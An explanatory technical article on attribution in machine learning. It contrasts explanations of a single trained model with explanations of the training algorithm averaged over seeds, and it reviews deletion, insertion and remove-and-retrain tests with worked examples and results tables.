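# Whether an attribution explains one trained model or the training algorithm, and how to test each

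## What is being explained: one trained model or the procedure that trains it

In machine learning, an attribution is a set of scores for how much each input feature, training example or internal component contributed to a model's output. Engineers use attributions to find faults in models, companies use them to give reasons for automated decisions, and scientists use them to learn about the data. Three largely separate research communities developed these methods. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares their definitions of attribution.

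Feature attribution gives a score to each part of the input. When a bank's model rejects a loan application, the scores assign a share of the rejection to income, existing debts, length of employment and so on. For images, a simple method covers one patch of the picture with a grey square and records how much the prediction changes.

Data attribution scores each training example. For example, when a spam filter puts a dentist's reminder in the junk folder, the scores can link the mistake to a few dozen mislabelled training messages. The direct way to get a score is to leave one example out, retrain and compare the two models.

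Component attribution gives a score to each internal part of the model, such as a neuron or a layer. If a translation model mistranslates "bank" as a river bank when the text means a savings bank, an engineer can switch off each part in turn and see when the translated word changes.

Each of these scores depends on a counterfactual: what the output would have been if something had been removed or changed. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) counts 26 feature-attribution methods that work by removal and describes each by three choices: how to remove a feature, which model behaviour to measure, and how to summarise the results as scores. The first choice matters most here. One method may overwrite the feature's value and rerun the same model, while another may train a separate model without the feature. These two ways of removing a feature can give opposite answers.

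### Training runs and seeds

Training a neural network starts from random weights. The training program feeds the network examples in small batches, in random order, and adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce the error. Many programs also switch off randomly chosen units at each step, a technique called dropout. A training run is this process carried out once from start to finish, and the seed is the number that fixes its random choices.

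Everything else belongs to the training algorithm: the architecture, the optimiser (the rule for adjusting weights) and settings such as the step size. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, counts the dataset in as well. Retraining tests change the dataset, so it is handier to keep it apart and write

$$f_s = A(D, s),$$

where the algorithm $A$, applied to the data $D$ with seed $s$, yields the model $f_s$.

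Training a neural network with two different seeds gives two different models because its error, as a function of its weights, has many low points, and small differences early in training can lead to different ones. The error of a regularised linear model has only one low point. When Jordan repeatedly trained such a model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the standard deviation of its accuracy was less than 0.01 percentage points.

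Jordan then trained a neural network on the same photographs 60,000 times, changing only the seed. Average accuracy on the test images was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 points. Much of that spread comes from the limited number of test images, and Jordan estimates that it would be 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of similar photographs. The networks are therefore about equally accurate, but they get different images right. One test image was classified correctly in 36.2% of the runs and another in 60.7%, and whether a network got the first right barely predicted whether it got the second right. Any one network either classifies the first image correctly or doesn't, while the training algorithm produces a network that does so 36.2% of the time.

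Attributions also change with the random seed. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in initial weights, only in batch order, only in dropout, or in all three. For up to about half of the CIFAR-10 test images, at least two of the networks with accuracy within three points of the best predicted different classes. This measure can easily be high, because an image counts even if only one network differs from the rest. Apicella and colleagues then compared the features that four attribution methods scored highest in pairs of networks that put an input in the same class. On tabular data, networks with different initial weights generally shared fewer top features than networks that differed only in batch order or dropout. The gap was smaller on images.

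Some of this disagreement could come from the attribution methods themselves. SHAP, a widely used family of methods, divides a prediction among the features by averaging what each one adds over many combinations of the others. Its common estimators sample those combinations at random, so the scores can change even when the model and the input stay fixed, as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) varies the model's seed and the explainer's seed separately, for models built on data from four courses. The importance scores varied a great deal across five model seeds but much less across five explainer seeds, so most of the variation came from real differences between models. In two of the courses, the explainer's seed made almost no difference.

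It is less clear how far this applies to language models. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers fifty training runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters, and reports highly consistent training dynamics with some outlier runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. Late in training, these probabilities became more similar again among the larger models, but never did among the smaller ones. Both studies concern behaviour and representations, so neither shows how much an attribution for a large language model depends on the model's seed.

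### Two choices that people run together

Anyone who tests an attribution by removing things has two decisions to make.

One choice in a removal test is whether to refit the weights after the removal. In a frozen-model test, the tester keeps the trained weights and removes part of the input or the network. In a retraining test, the tester removes that part first and trains new models without it. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) notes that the predictions of these separately trained models are not based on the original model. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), Fisher, Rudin and Dominici make a similar point about the old practice of fitting a model twice, with and without a variable, and comparing the losses. The difference in loss depends on two models, so it cannot measure how much either one relies on the variable. They call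 it "algorithm reliance" because the two models have the fitting algorithm in common.

The other decision is whether to ask a model-specific question, about one trained model, or an algorithm-level question, about what the training algorithm produces on average over seeds.

The two decisions are separate, though they probably look like one because the usual frozen-model test measures a single network and the usual retraining test measures an average. Other pairings exist. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) gets an algorithm-level result from frozen models by computing an ordinary importance score on each of several fitted models, with every feature present during training, and averaging the scores. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) retrain on changed data but hold the initial weights, the data order and every other random choice fixed, so the result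 concerns one particular run.

Write $r$ for the thing removed and $m$ for the quantity measured, say the error on test data or the output for one input. Let $f_s^{-r}$ be the trained model with $r$ taken out and the remaining weights untouched, and let $D^{-r}$ be the training data without $r$. (If $r$ is a component, the architecture changes and the data stay the same.) The effect of removing $r$ then has four versions:

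| | One run, with seed $s$ | Average over runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights frozen** | $m(f_s^{-r}) - m(f_s)$ <br> Example: a deletion test on one trained network | $\mathbb{E}_s[m(f_s^{-r}) - m(f_s)]$ <br> Example: frozen-model importance averaged over refitted models |
| **Weights refitted** | $m(A(D^{-r}, s)) - m(A(D, s))$ <br> Example: fixed-seed retraining | $\mathbb{E}_s[m(A(D^{-r}, s)) - m(A(D, s))]$ <br> Examples: ROAR, datamodels |

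A deletion test removes the highest-scored input features and measures how the model's output falls. ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", removes the highest-scored features from every training and test input, trains new models and measures their accuracy. A datamodel is a simple, usually linear, function that predicts a model's output from which examples were in its training set. Researchers fit it to the outputs of many models trained on different subsets of the training data.

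Training examples do not fit naturally in the top row. A tester can blank out a pixel or switch off a neuron in a finished network, but cannot remove a training example this way because it has already influenced the weights. Directly testing what would have happened without the example requires retraining, so the choice between one run and an average over runs matters more in data attribution than elsewhere.

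The average in the right-hand column can be taken over different things. A fitted model depends on its seed and on its training sample, and *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) treats these as separate sources of error in an importance score. The formulas above average over seeds with the dataset held fixed. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* averages over models fitted to different training data, so its averages reflect both sources.

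Why not simply use the average as an answer about the single run? Ilyas and Engstrom give the reason in one line of algebra. Suppose $g(D)$ is a prediction of a model's output made from its training data alone, without the seed. Its expected squared error splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[(g(D) - m(f_s))^2\big] = \big(g(D) - \mathbb{E}_s[m(f_s)]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_s[m(f_s)].$$

A better method can shrink the first term, which is zero when $g$ predicts the average exactly. The second term comes from the random choices in training and does not depend on $g$. If $m$ is 1 when the network gets Jordan's first image right and 0 when it gets it wrong, the best prediction is 0.362, which still leaves an average squared error of 0.362 × 0.638, or about 0.23. Once every random choice is fixed, each dataset leads to one output, so the variance is zero and a perfect prediction is possible, at least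 in principle.

### A feature and its copy

A small example shows how the cells differ. Let $x$ have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the target be $y = x$. The learner receives two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both equal to $x$. It uses only one of them, and the seed determines which one. Half the seeds give the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, and the other half give $f(x_1, x_2) = x_2$. Every model predicts perfectly, so the squared error is 0 before any feature is removed.

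Start with a frozen model that uses $x_1$. Deleting a feature here means setting it to its mean, 0. With $x_1$ deleted the model outputs 0 for every input, and its mean squared error is $\mathbb{E}[(x - 0)^2] = 1$, the variance of $x$. With $x_2$ deleted nothing changes, because the model never looked at it. For a model that uses $x_2$ the two results trade places, and over all seeds each deletion costs ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. (The manner of deletion matters for the size of these numbers. If the tester shuffled the values of the used feature among the inputs instead, the error would rise to 2, since the prediction would then be an independent draw of $x$.)

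If we retrain the model without $x_1$, it uses $x_2$ and still predicts perfectly, so removing $x_1$ adds no error. The same holds for $x_2$. If we retrain without either, the model can do no better than predict the mean every time, and its error is 1.

| Removed | Frozen model that uses $x_1$ | Frozen models, averaged over seeds | Retrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
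| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All of these answers are correct, but to different questions: what this model uses, what models of this kind use on average, and what a new model would lack.

Testing an attribution method against the wrong target gives misleading results. Scores of (1, 0) describe the first model exactly but fail a retraining test, because removing the first feature and retraining makes no difference. Scores of (0, 0) pass that test perfectly but miss the first model's reliance on the first feature. Scores of (0.5, 0.5) are right on average but wrong for every model in the family, since no model loses 0.5 when either feature is deleted. As a description of any one model, they have a squared error of 0.25 per feature, which is the variance term from the formula above.

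In the retraining column, each feature scores 0 alone but the pair scores 1, so the single-feature scores do not add up to the effect of removing both. Someone who dropped both features because each scored 0 would lose all the performance the two provide together.

Fixed-seed retraining and the average over seeds share a column in this table because every retrained model with at least one feature left has zero error. They give different results when the measurement depends on which feature the model uses. Suppose the second thermometer breaks, so that an input arrives with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, and let $m$ be the output for that input. A model that uses $x_1$ outputs 1, and would still output 1 if it were retrained with the same seed but without $x_2$. A model that uses $x_2$ outputs 0, and retraining without $x_2$ forces it to use $x_1$, which raises the output to 1. The effect of removing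 $x_2$ before training is thus 0 for one seed, 1 for another and 0.5 on average.

Features are rarely exact copies of each other, but they are often strongly correlated. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when correlated features are on an equal footing, no ranking of them can be faithful (it reflects the model), stable (it survives retraining) and complete (it puts every pair in order). Given two such features, some of the near-equally good models rely more on the first and others on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model must therefore change from one model to the next unless it declares the two features tied, which makes it incomplete.

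The training algorithm affects how unevenly attribution scores are split between two correlated features. Gradient boosting builds a model from many small decision trees, each correcting the last. Under idealised assumptions, Caraker and colleagues derive that the feature chosen first outscores the other by a factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between them. This factor is about 5 at a correlation of 0.9 and grows without limit as the two features approach exact copies. In random forests, which grow their trees independently, the imbalance shrinks as trees are added. Caraker and colleagues found unstable attributions in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

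Caraker and colleagues address this by averaging SHAP scores over an ensemble, and with 25 or more models they put the rate of flipped rankings below 1%. The averaged scores are stable because they describe the training procedure rather than any one model. Caraker and colleagues stress that SHAP computes the right values for each model it receives, so the instability doesn't mean the method is faulty. A single list of scores cannot describe both one model and all the others trained the same way.

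### Which decision needs which answer

Someone who audits a deployed model needs to explain that frozen model, from its single training run, because a refused loan applicant was scored by one particular set of weights. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, studied this case using records from a lending site. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts default and scored each applicant's features with two versions of SHAP. The "interventional" version gives credit only to features that the model uses. The "observational" version also fills in unknown features from their correlations with known ones, so a feature that the model doesn't use can get credit if it is correlated with one that the model does use. They then set each applicant's top-ranked features to their average values, one after another up to ten, and measured the predicted odds of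 default. The odds fell much further under the interventional ranking. This trial is a deletion test on a frozen model, so it favours scores that track how the model works, but that bias is appropriate when explaining a decision to the applicant.

In lending, income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated, and over twenty retrainings SHAP can name income as the top factor about half the time and the ratio the other half. Caraker and colleagues call the resulting notice to the applicant a coin flip. That is a fair complaint about how the lender came to have this model rather than a similar one, but it does not make the notice false, because the notice names what drove this refusal. The objection is stronger if the bank refits its model every few months. An applicant who improves the feature named in the letter may then be assessed by a new model that ignores it, so the average attribution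 over seeds becomes the better guide.

An auditor may also ask which training examples influenced a particular output. Answering this for a single run requires fixed-seed retraining, which needs the original training algorithm and its random choices, and outsiders rarely have these. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, consider an auditor who has only the finished weights, as with a model downloaded from the internet. They argue that this auditor should ask how sensitive the finished model is to an example instead of what the example contributed during training, and should measure that sensitivity by training the model a little further with and without the example.

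Choosing data for the next run is an algorithm-level question, and it requires refitting. Nobody knows what the next seed will do, so the useful number is the average effect of adding or dropping the data across new models. A team that can do only one large run gets a single draw, so the spread around the average is part of its risk. The same reasoning applies to features that cost money to collect. In the thermometer example, retraining shows that the owner can sell either instrument, regardless of which one the current model uses, provided the owner also tests removing both before selling the second. Good single-run methods are still useful here, since averaging a near-perfect one over seeds gives a near-perfect algorithm-level method, as Ilyas and Engstrom observe.

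Claims about the data are harder to classify as explaining either a model or its training procedure. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) separates "model audit", which studies the model itself, from "scientific inference", which uses the model to learn about the world. It traces several disputes over importance measures to people not saying which they mean. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes a scientist who wants to learn about the world and computes two feature rankings for a random forest, one by shuffling each feature in the fitted model and the other by refitting the model without each feature in turn. Only refitting involves new models, and neither ranking is yet a claim about the world.

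Chen and colleagues also ran a test for the scientific goal. They took gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise, so they knew the true answer. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that keeps few features and tends to pick one from each correlated group. This time the observational version recovered more of the true genes, because it assigned credit to correlated genes that the Lasso had left out. Both versions explained one fixed model without refitting. "True to the data" in their sense is therefore easy to confuse with "averaged over seeds", but does not mean the same thing.

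Averaging over seeds alone does not give a fact about the data either. Suppose the learner in the thermometer example always used the first column, whatever the seed. The frozen-model average would change from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0), although the data would be the same. The retraining results would not change, because performance would still drop by 0 when either feature is removed and by 1 when both are. These results are closer to a fact about the data, since any learner able to copy a feature to its output would produce them. They support the claim that either feature is enough to predict $y$ and that a model needs at least one. None of the four cells can show whether $x_1$ or $x_2$ has anything to do with producing $y$, because the two features are always equal in these data.

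## Testing a feature attribution on the network as trained

The cheapest check on a feature attribution is a deletion test. It needs only one trained network, some inputs and a ranking of each input's features. Bach and colleagues had the basic idea, flipping single pixels in binary images, and Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to regions of colour photographs. The procedure is:

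1. Compute the attribution for an image and sort the image's regions from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Run the network and record its score for the class it predicts.
3. Replace the top region with something uninformative, run the same network again and record its score for the same class.
4. Replace the next region as well, and carry on down the ranking.
5. Plot the score against the share of the image replaced, and take an area to turn the curve into one number.

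Samek and colleagues filled squares of 9 × 9 pixels with random values and stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image. Their summary number is the area over the perturbation curve,

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle,$$

where $f$ is the class score, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, $L$ is the number of replacements and the angle brackets denote an average over images. If the ranking puts the decisive regions first, the score falls early and the area is large.

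Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, gave the deletion test its usual name and added an insertion test. The deletion test sets pixels to zero until none are left. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, highest-ranked first. Each test's score is the area *under* the curve of class probability against the share of pixels changed. Since that share runs from 0 to 1, the area is the average probability of the class along the way. A lower score is better for deletion and a higher score for insertion. On ResNet50, a standard image classifier, their own attribution method, RISE, scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion. Grad-CAM, a method based on gradients, scored 0.123 and 0.677.

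The deletion and insertion tests can give conflicting results when an image contains more evidence than the network needs. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs and either one is enough for the network to predict "dog". Deleting one dog hardly changes the score, but inserting that same dog onto a blurred canvas raises the score almost to its maximum.

### What a good curve establishes

A curve that falls steeply shows that this network's output depends on the top-ranked features when the tester replaces them by this rule. The result is specific to this model, because a new model might not depend on those features.

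A network may rely on features that a person would not choose. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a car by the road under it. An attribution that highlights the road scores badly against a box drawn around the car, but it rightly scores well in a deletion test, because the classifier uses the road.

Deleting parts of an image in almost any order will eventually lower the network's score, so Samek and colleagues compared each attribution method with a random order. On one of their three datasets, rankings based on the gradient did worse than random. The results can also depend on how much of the image is deleted. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) reports that this method made the score fall by far the fastest at first, but that the decline then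 stagnated. A tester who stops early may therefore prefer a different method from one who deletes the whole image.

Deletion curves also don't test the size of the scores, only their order. Attributions of (10, 1) and (1.1, 1) give the same deletion order and the same area under the curve, although the first feature's score is ten times the second's in one and only 1.1 times in the other.

### The replacement value can decide the winner

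A network with a fixed number of inputs cannot simply go without one, so the tester has to put something in its place. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish three ways to define the output when only a set $S$ of features is present:

- **Fixed value:** $f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$, where $x'$ is a reference such as a black image or the dataset average.
- **Marginal sampling:** the average of $f(x_S, X'_{\bar S})$, with the missing features drawn from a reference distribution without regard to the ones that remain.
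- **Conditional sampling:** $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$, with the missing features drawn to fit the ones that remain.

Marginal and conditional sampling agree in general only if the features are independent, and neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

Even a very simple model shows what is at stake. Let the output be $3a + 5b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the brightness of two patches, and take an image with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, so that the output is 5.5. Saliency, which scores a feature by its gradient, gives 3 and 5 and ranks $b$ first. Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, which gives 3 and 2.5 and ranks $a$ first. The deletion test then depends on the new values that each rule supplies:

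| Replacement rule | New $a$, $b$ | Output without $a$ | Output without $b$ | Area, $a$ first | Area, $b$ first | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0, 0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.63 | 2.88 | gradient × input |
| Dataset average | 0.8, 0.1 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 4.55 | 3.85 | saliency |
| Blur | 0.6, 0.4 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 4.48 | 4.83 | gradient × input |
| Sampled infill (average draw) | 0.9, 0.3 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 5.03 | 4.68 | saliency |

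The model, the image and both attributions are the same in every row. Replacing a patch lowers the output by the patch's weight times the drop in brightness, so a bright patch that is close to the dataset average matters a lot when replaced with black and very little when replaced with that average.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, show that for linear models, which methods get the best deletion score depends on how the tester perturbs the features. If the tester replaces features with zero, gradient × input gets the best possible score, as do Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion (covering one part of the image at a time). If the tester adds uniform noise instead, saliency and a smoothed version of it score best. The average effect of the noise depends only on a feature's weight, so methods that also take account of its value lose their advantage. They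 also compared more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 and found that the deletion ranking changed heavily with the replacement value. Someone who wanted a particular method to score best could probably find a replacement rule that favoured it.

Petsiuk and colleagues used different rules in their deletion and insertion tests for practical reasons. A good classifier can often recover a small blurred region from its surroundings, so blurring removes too little for the deletion test. Inserting pixels onto a plain canvas creates sharp outlines, and an oval patch on grey may lead the network to predict "balloon".

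### Inputs unlike the training data

The balloon example illustrates the main objection to these tests, which is that the curve doesn't distinguish between two possible causes of a fall in the score. The missing region may have held the evidence for the class, or the altered image may be so unlike anything in the training data that the network fails for that reason alone.

The extra damage can change the ranking of methods if it differs between attributions. It may differ because some attributions highlight one compact region and others highlight scattered pixels. Removing those pixels leaves holes of different shapes, and a network may cope with one shape much better than the other. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) found that a plain removal test sometimes scored completely random explanations above explanations that agreed with the known truth.

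Insertion is more exposed to the objection than deletion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because it starts from the real image and moves away gradually, whereas insertion starts far away. Picard and colleagues measured how far each altered image was from its nearest neighbour in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score built up while the images were far from normal data, whereas most of the deletion score built up while they were still close. Insertion rankings were more stable than deletion rankings when the replacement value changed, but Picard and colleagues attribute this to the strange starting image, since the methods that score well are those that get the network away from it fastest.

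They also found that the more information an existing rule removed, the further it pushed the images from the training data. They propose generating a replacement image for each network that brings the activity in the network's second-to-last layer close to zero. This gave a better balance between removing information and staying close to the training data, and it leaves the explained network unchanged.

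### Repairs that avoid a full retraining

ROAR, covered in the next section, addresses the objection by training new models on the altered inputs. Three other proposals are meant to avoid that extra computation, and they differ in whether they still test the network that the attribution explains.

**ROAD** (remove and debias) changes only the infill. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving 1/6 to each direct neighbour and 1/12 to each diagonal one (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022, *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*). If some neighbours are also missing, ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise. The network's weights stay frozen, so ROAD tests the network being explained.

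Rong and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with eight attribution methods. A consistent test should rank the methods similarly whether it removes the most important pixels first or the least important first. With a fixed replacement value and no retraining, the rank correlation between the two orders was 0.01; with the new infill it was 0.58. The rankings also came close to those obtained with retraining, and testing one attribution method took 33 seconds, compared with more than an hour for ROAR. (The name needs some care. Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, describe ROAD as a retraining test, but Rong and colleagues gave the name to the version without retraining.)

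Better infill can put back what the tester meant to remove. Picard and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A good attribution ranks the snow first, but when the tester removes it, a generative model fills the gap with more snow. The classifier's score does not fall, so the correct attribution does badly on the test.

**EVAL-X**, from *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021), evaluates attributions with a separate network, trained on inputs in which each feature has a 50% chance of being masked. Masked inputs therefore resemble the evaluator's training data, and with ideal training it learns the probability of each class given any subset of the features. The same evaluator can test every attribution method because its training masks don't depend on any of them.

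Jethani and colleagues tested L2X, a method that trains one network to select pixels and another to classify the image from those pixels. On handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel because the selecting network had classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in the pixel's position. When the evaluator received the same selections, its accuracy was 11.4%, about chance for ten digits. With selections from their own method, the evaluator's accuracy was 86.7%.

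This test is always run on a separate evaluator network, not the one being explained. Jethani and colleagues allow the evaluator to be trained to predict either the true labels, in which case the result is about the data, or the outputs of a trained model. In the second case, the explained network only supplies the training targets, which are its outputs on complete inputs.

**F-Fidelity** falls between the two. Zheng and colleagues take a copy of the explained network and train it further on inputs with random parts removed. They then test the attribution on this copy by removing a random portion of the top-ranked features, never a larger share than was removed in the extra training. Because that training changes the copy's weights, the test is run on a network similar to the explained one but not identical to it.

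To check F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues made a series of attributions with a known order of quality by adding more and more noise to a reasonable one. They assumed that each addition made the attribution worse. A perfect test that removes the top features first would have a rank correlation of −1 with the known order. For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, plain removal scored 0.81 and ROAR 0.99, so both nearly reversed the order. F-Fidelity scored −0.60.

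The extra training may not explain F-Fidelity's results. An earlier test, R-Fidelity, also removes a random portion of the top features but keeps the original weights. It matched F-Fidelity in three of the four image comparisons, reaching −1 in each, and did worse only in the Grad-CAM comparison (0.20). Removing only some of the top features was therefore often enough, and the tester could have used the explained network without training it further.

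### What the repairs give up

The thermometer example shows a cost that all three repairs share. In the frozen model that uses $x_1$, setting $x_1$ to its mean raised the error from 0 to 1. Now try the repairs in their ideal form:

- **Perfect conditional infill** works out the missing reading from $x_2$, which is identical. The model receives the value it would have received anyway, and the error stays at 0.
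- **A perfect evaluator** predicts from whichever reading is present. This is true even if it learned from the frozen model's outputs instead of the labels, because on real data those outputs equal $x_2$ as well as $x_1$. The error is again 0.
- **Further training on random masks** changes what the model uses. If each reading is masked independently half of the time, the best linear model gives both readings a weight of 2/3, whichever one the original used. Its error is 1/9 with both readings and 1/9 with either one alone, so removing $x_1$ adds nothing.

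Each repair gives an effect of 0 for both $x_1$ and $x_2$, the same as retraining. The better a repair works, the more it measures whether the remaining features could replace the missing one, and the less it shows which feature this network uses. This shift is only partial because real infill and evaluators are imperfect. It will be largest where features are strongly correlated. Rong and colleagues put the correlation between directly neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 at 0.89.

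Park and colleagues describe a related weakness. If any one of several pixels is enough to tell two classes apart, accuracy under ROAR drops only after all of them have been removed, so two attributions that rank these pixels differently get the same result. Park and colleagues argue that ROAD and EVAL-X have the same problem. A frozen network can rely on one of the pixels much more than on the others, in which case their order matters.

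### Should an explanation include the odd behaviour?

There is a good case for leaving strange inputs in the test. Samek and colleagues write that a heatmap "always represents the classifier's view", and they count a region as relevant if replacing its contents in arbitrary ways lowers the score. On this view, if a network predicts "balloon" for an oval patch on grey, that behavior is a real product of its weights, and an explanation of that network should report it.

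In the thermometer example, the model that uses $x_1$ and the model that uses $x_2$ give identical outputs on every realistic input, because the two readings always match. Their outputs can differ only on unrealistic inputs, such as one with $x_1$ set to 0 while $x_2$ stays at 1. If a thermometer breaks, it matters which reading the model uses, and the owner can't learn this beforehand from a test that uses only realistic inputs.

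But covering part of an image with a black square directly tests only how the network responds to black squares. The response explains the prediction for the *original* image only if blackening is a sensible way to remove evidence, and the balloon example shows that it can add evidence instead. Dark patches are a reasonable choice for a camera whose lens gets dirty. A lender's auditor has less reason to set an applicant's income to zero when the model has only ever scored people with jobs. Because the result can depend on the replacement rule, a tester should name the rule and try at least one other. If the ranking of attributions changes, each result holds only for its own rule.

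### How far frozen-model tests agree

Deletion and insertion are two of many such tests. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three criteria that all use a fixed model. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when the selected features go, like a single step of deletion. Sufficiency is the fall when only those features remain, which is closer to insertion. Infidelity tests the size of the scores as well as their order: it changes the input by a random amount $I$ and compares the change in output that the attribution $\phi$ predicts with the change that occurs,

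$$\mathbb{E}_I\big[(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)])^2\big],$$

where $s$ is the model's score. Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of these criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. In their view the general demand that an explanation be faithful leaves several choices open, including which altered inputs count, and the tester has to justify those choices from the use of the explanation. For notices to refused credit applicants, they find that the setting supports some of the choices in one bank's proposed procedure and leaves others unresolved.

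Faithfulness measures can rank explanation methods in opposite orders, but *DocXEval* (2026) found agreement among most of the measures it compared on models that read documents. Samek's area measure agreed strongly with four others, and a further measure agreed moderately, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65. Two measures showed no correlation with the rest, and *DocXEval* had also found these two unreliable at separating the methods. The agreement is encouraging, but measures that alter inputs in similar ways can share a bias, so it doesn't answer the objection about unusual inputs.

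Agreement is also weaker evidence when a method has been optimised for the test. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises feature rankings directly for the insertion and deletion curves, then uses the insertion area minus the deletion area as its main measure. A high score on that measure shows that the optimisation worked. The score still describes the network accurately under the chosen replacement rule, but other rules provide a harder test, and the study also measures how the scores change with them. It adds a check that removes nothing from the input, which is to randomise the network's weights, recompute the attributions and compare them with the originals. If the attributions barely change, they contain little information about what the original weights had learned.

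## Testing a feature attribution by removing and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed ROAR to answer the main objection to deletion tests, which is that the altered images look unlike those the network was trained on. ROAR deletes pixels from the training images as well as the test images, and trains new networks on the altered training images. Because these networks have been trained on images with gaps, low accuracy probably means that the deletion removed useful information.

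### One stored network, then five new ones

The procedure is:

1. Train a network on the original images and store it.
2. Use the stored network to compute attribution scores for every image in the training set and the test set.
3. In each image, replace the highest-scored share of the pixels, say 30%, with the dataset's mean colour.
4. Train new networks on the altered training images, starting from random weights.
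5. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images and average it over the runs. Lower accuracy counts in the attribution method's favour.

A deletion test skips step 4 and runs the stored network on the altered test images.

Hooker and colleagues trained five new networks per setting, but all the attribution scores for a dataset came from one stored network. ROAR therefore checks scores from one training run against the average accuracy over other runs. Averaging makes the accuracy estimate reliable, but it doesn't show whether another stored network would have ranked the pixels the same way.

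Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring pixels on three datasets: ImageNet (1.28 million training photographs of all kinds of things), Food 101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). For each combination, they removed the top-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels, and they also ran a reversed version that kept the top pixels and removed the rest. This produced 540 altered datasets. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on each, for a total of 2,700.

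The attribution methods were compared with two controls, random pixel selection and a Sobel filter, which is a fixed formula that highlights edges. Neither control depends on a trained network, so any method that explains a network should beat both.

### Most of the fall disappears after retraining

With 90% of the pixels removed at random, new networks trained on the damaged images still classified 63.53% of the ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 76.68% on the original images. The network that had not been retrained got 0.5%. Retraining therefore recovered 63 of the 76 points of lost accuracy, which shows that most of the information about the label was still in the images, although the original network couldn't use it.

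Hooker and colleagues tried three basic attribution methods: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, which blocks negative signals as it traces the gradient back through the network. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so all three seemed to work. With retraining, they did worse than random in every setting, except that guided backpropagation did slightly better than random on each dataset at 10% removal.

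Other methods combine scores from 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad averages the scores, which did not help. For Integrated Gradients on ImageNet, accuracy with 90% of pixels removed was 69.77% with SmoothGrad and 68.20% without. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging, and VarGrad takes their variance. Both did far better than random.

The table gives the average accuracy of the new networks in percent. The last column comes from the reversed test, keep-and-retrain, where *higher* accuracy is better. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad start from plain gradients here.

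| Ranking | ImageNet, top 90% removed | Food 101, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | ImageNet, only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 | 63.60 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 | 65.79 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 | 67.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 | 70.38 |
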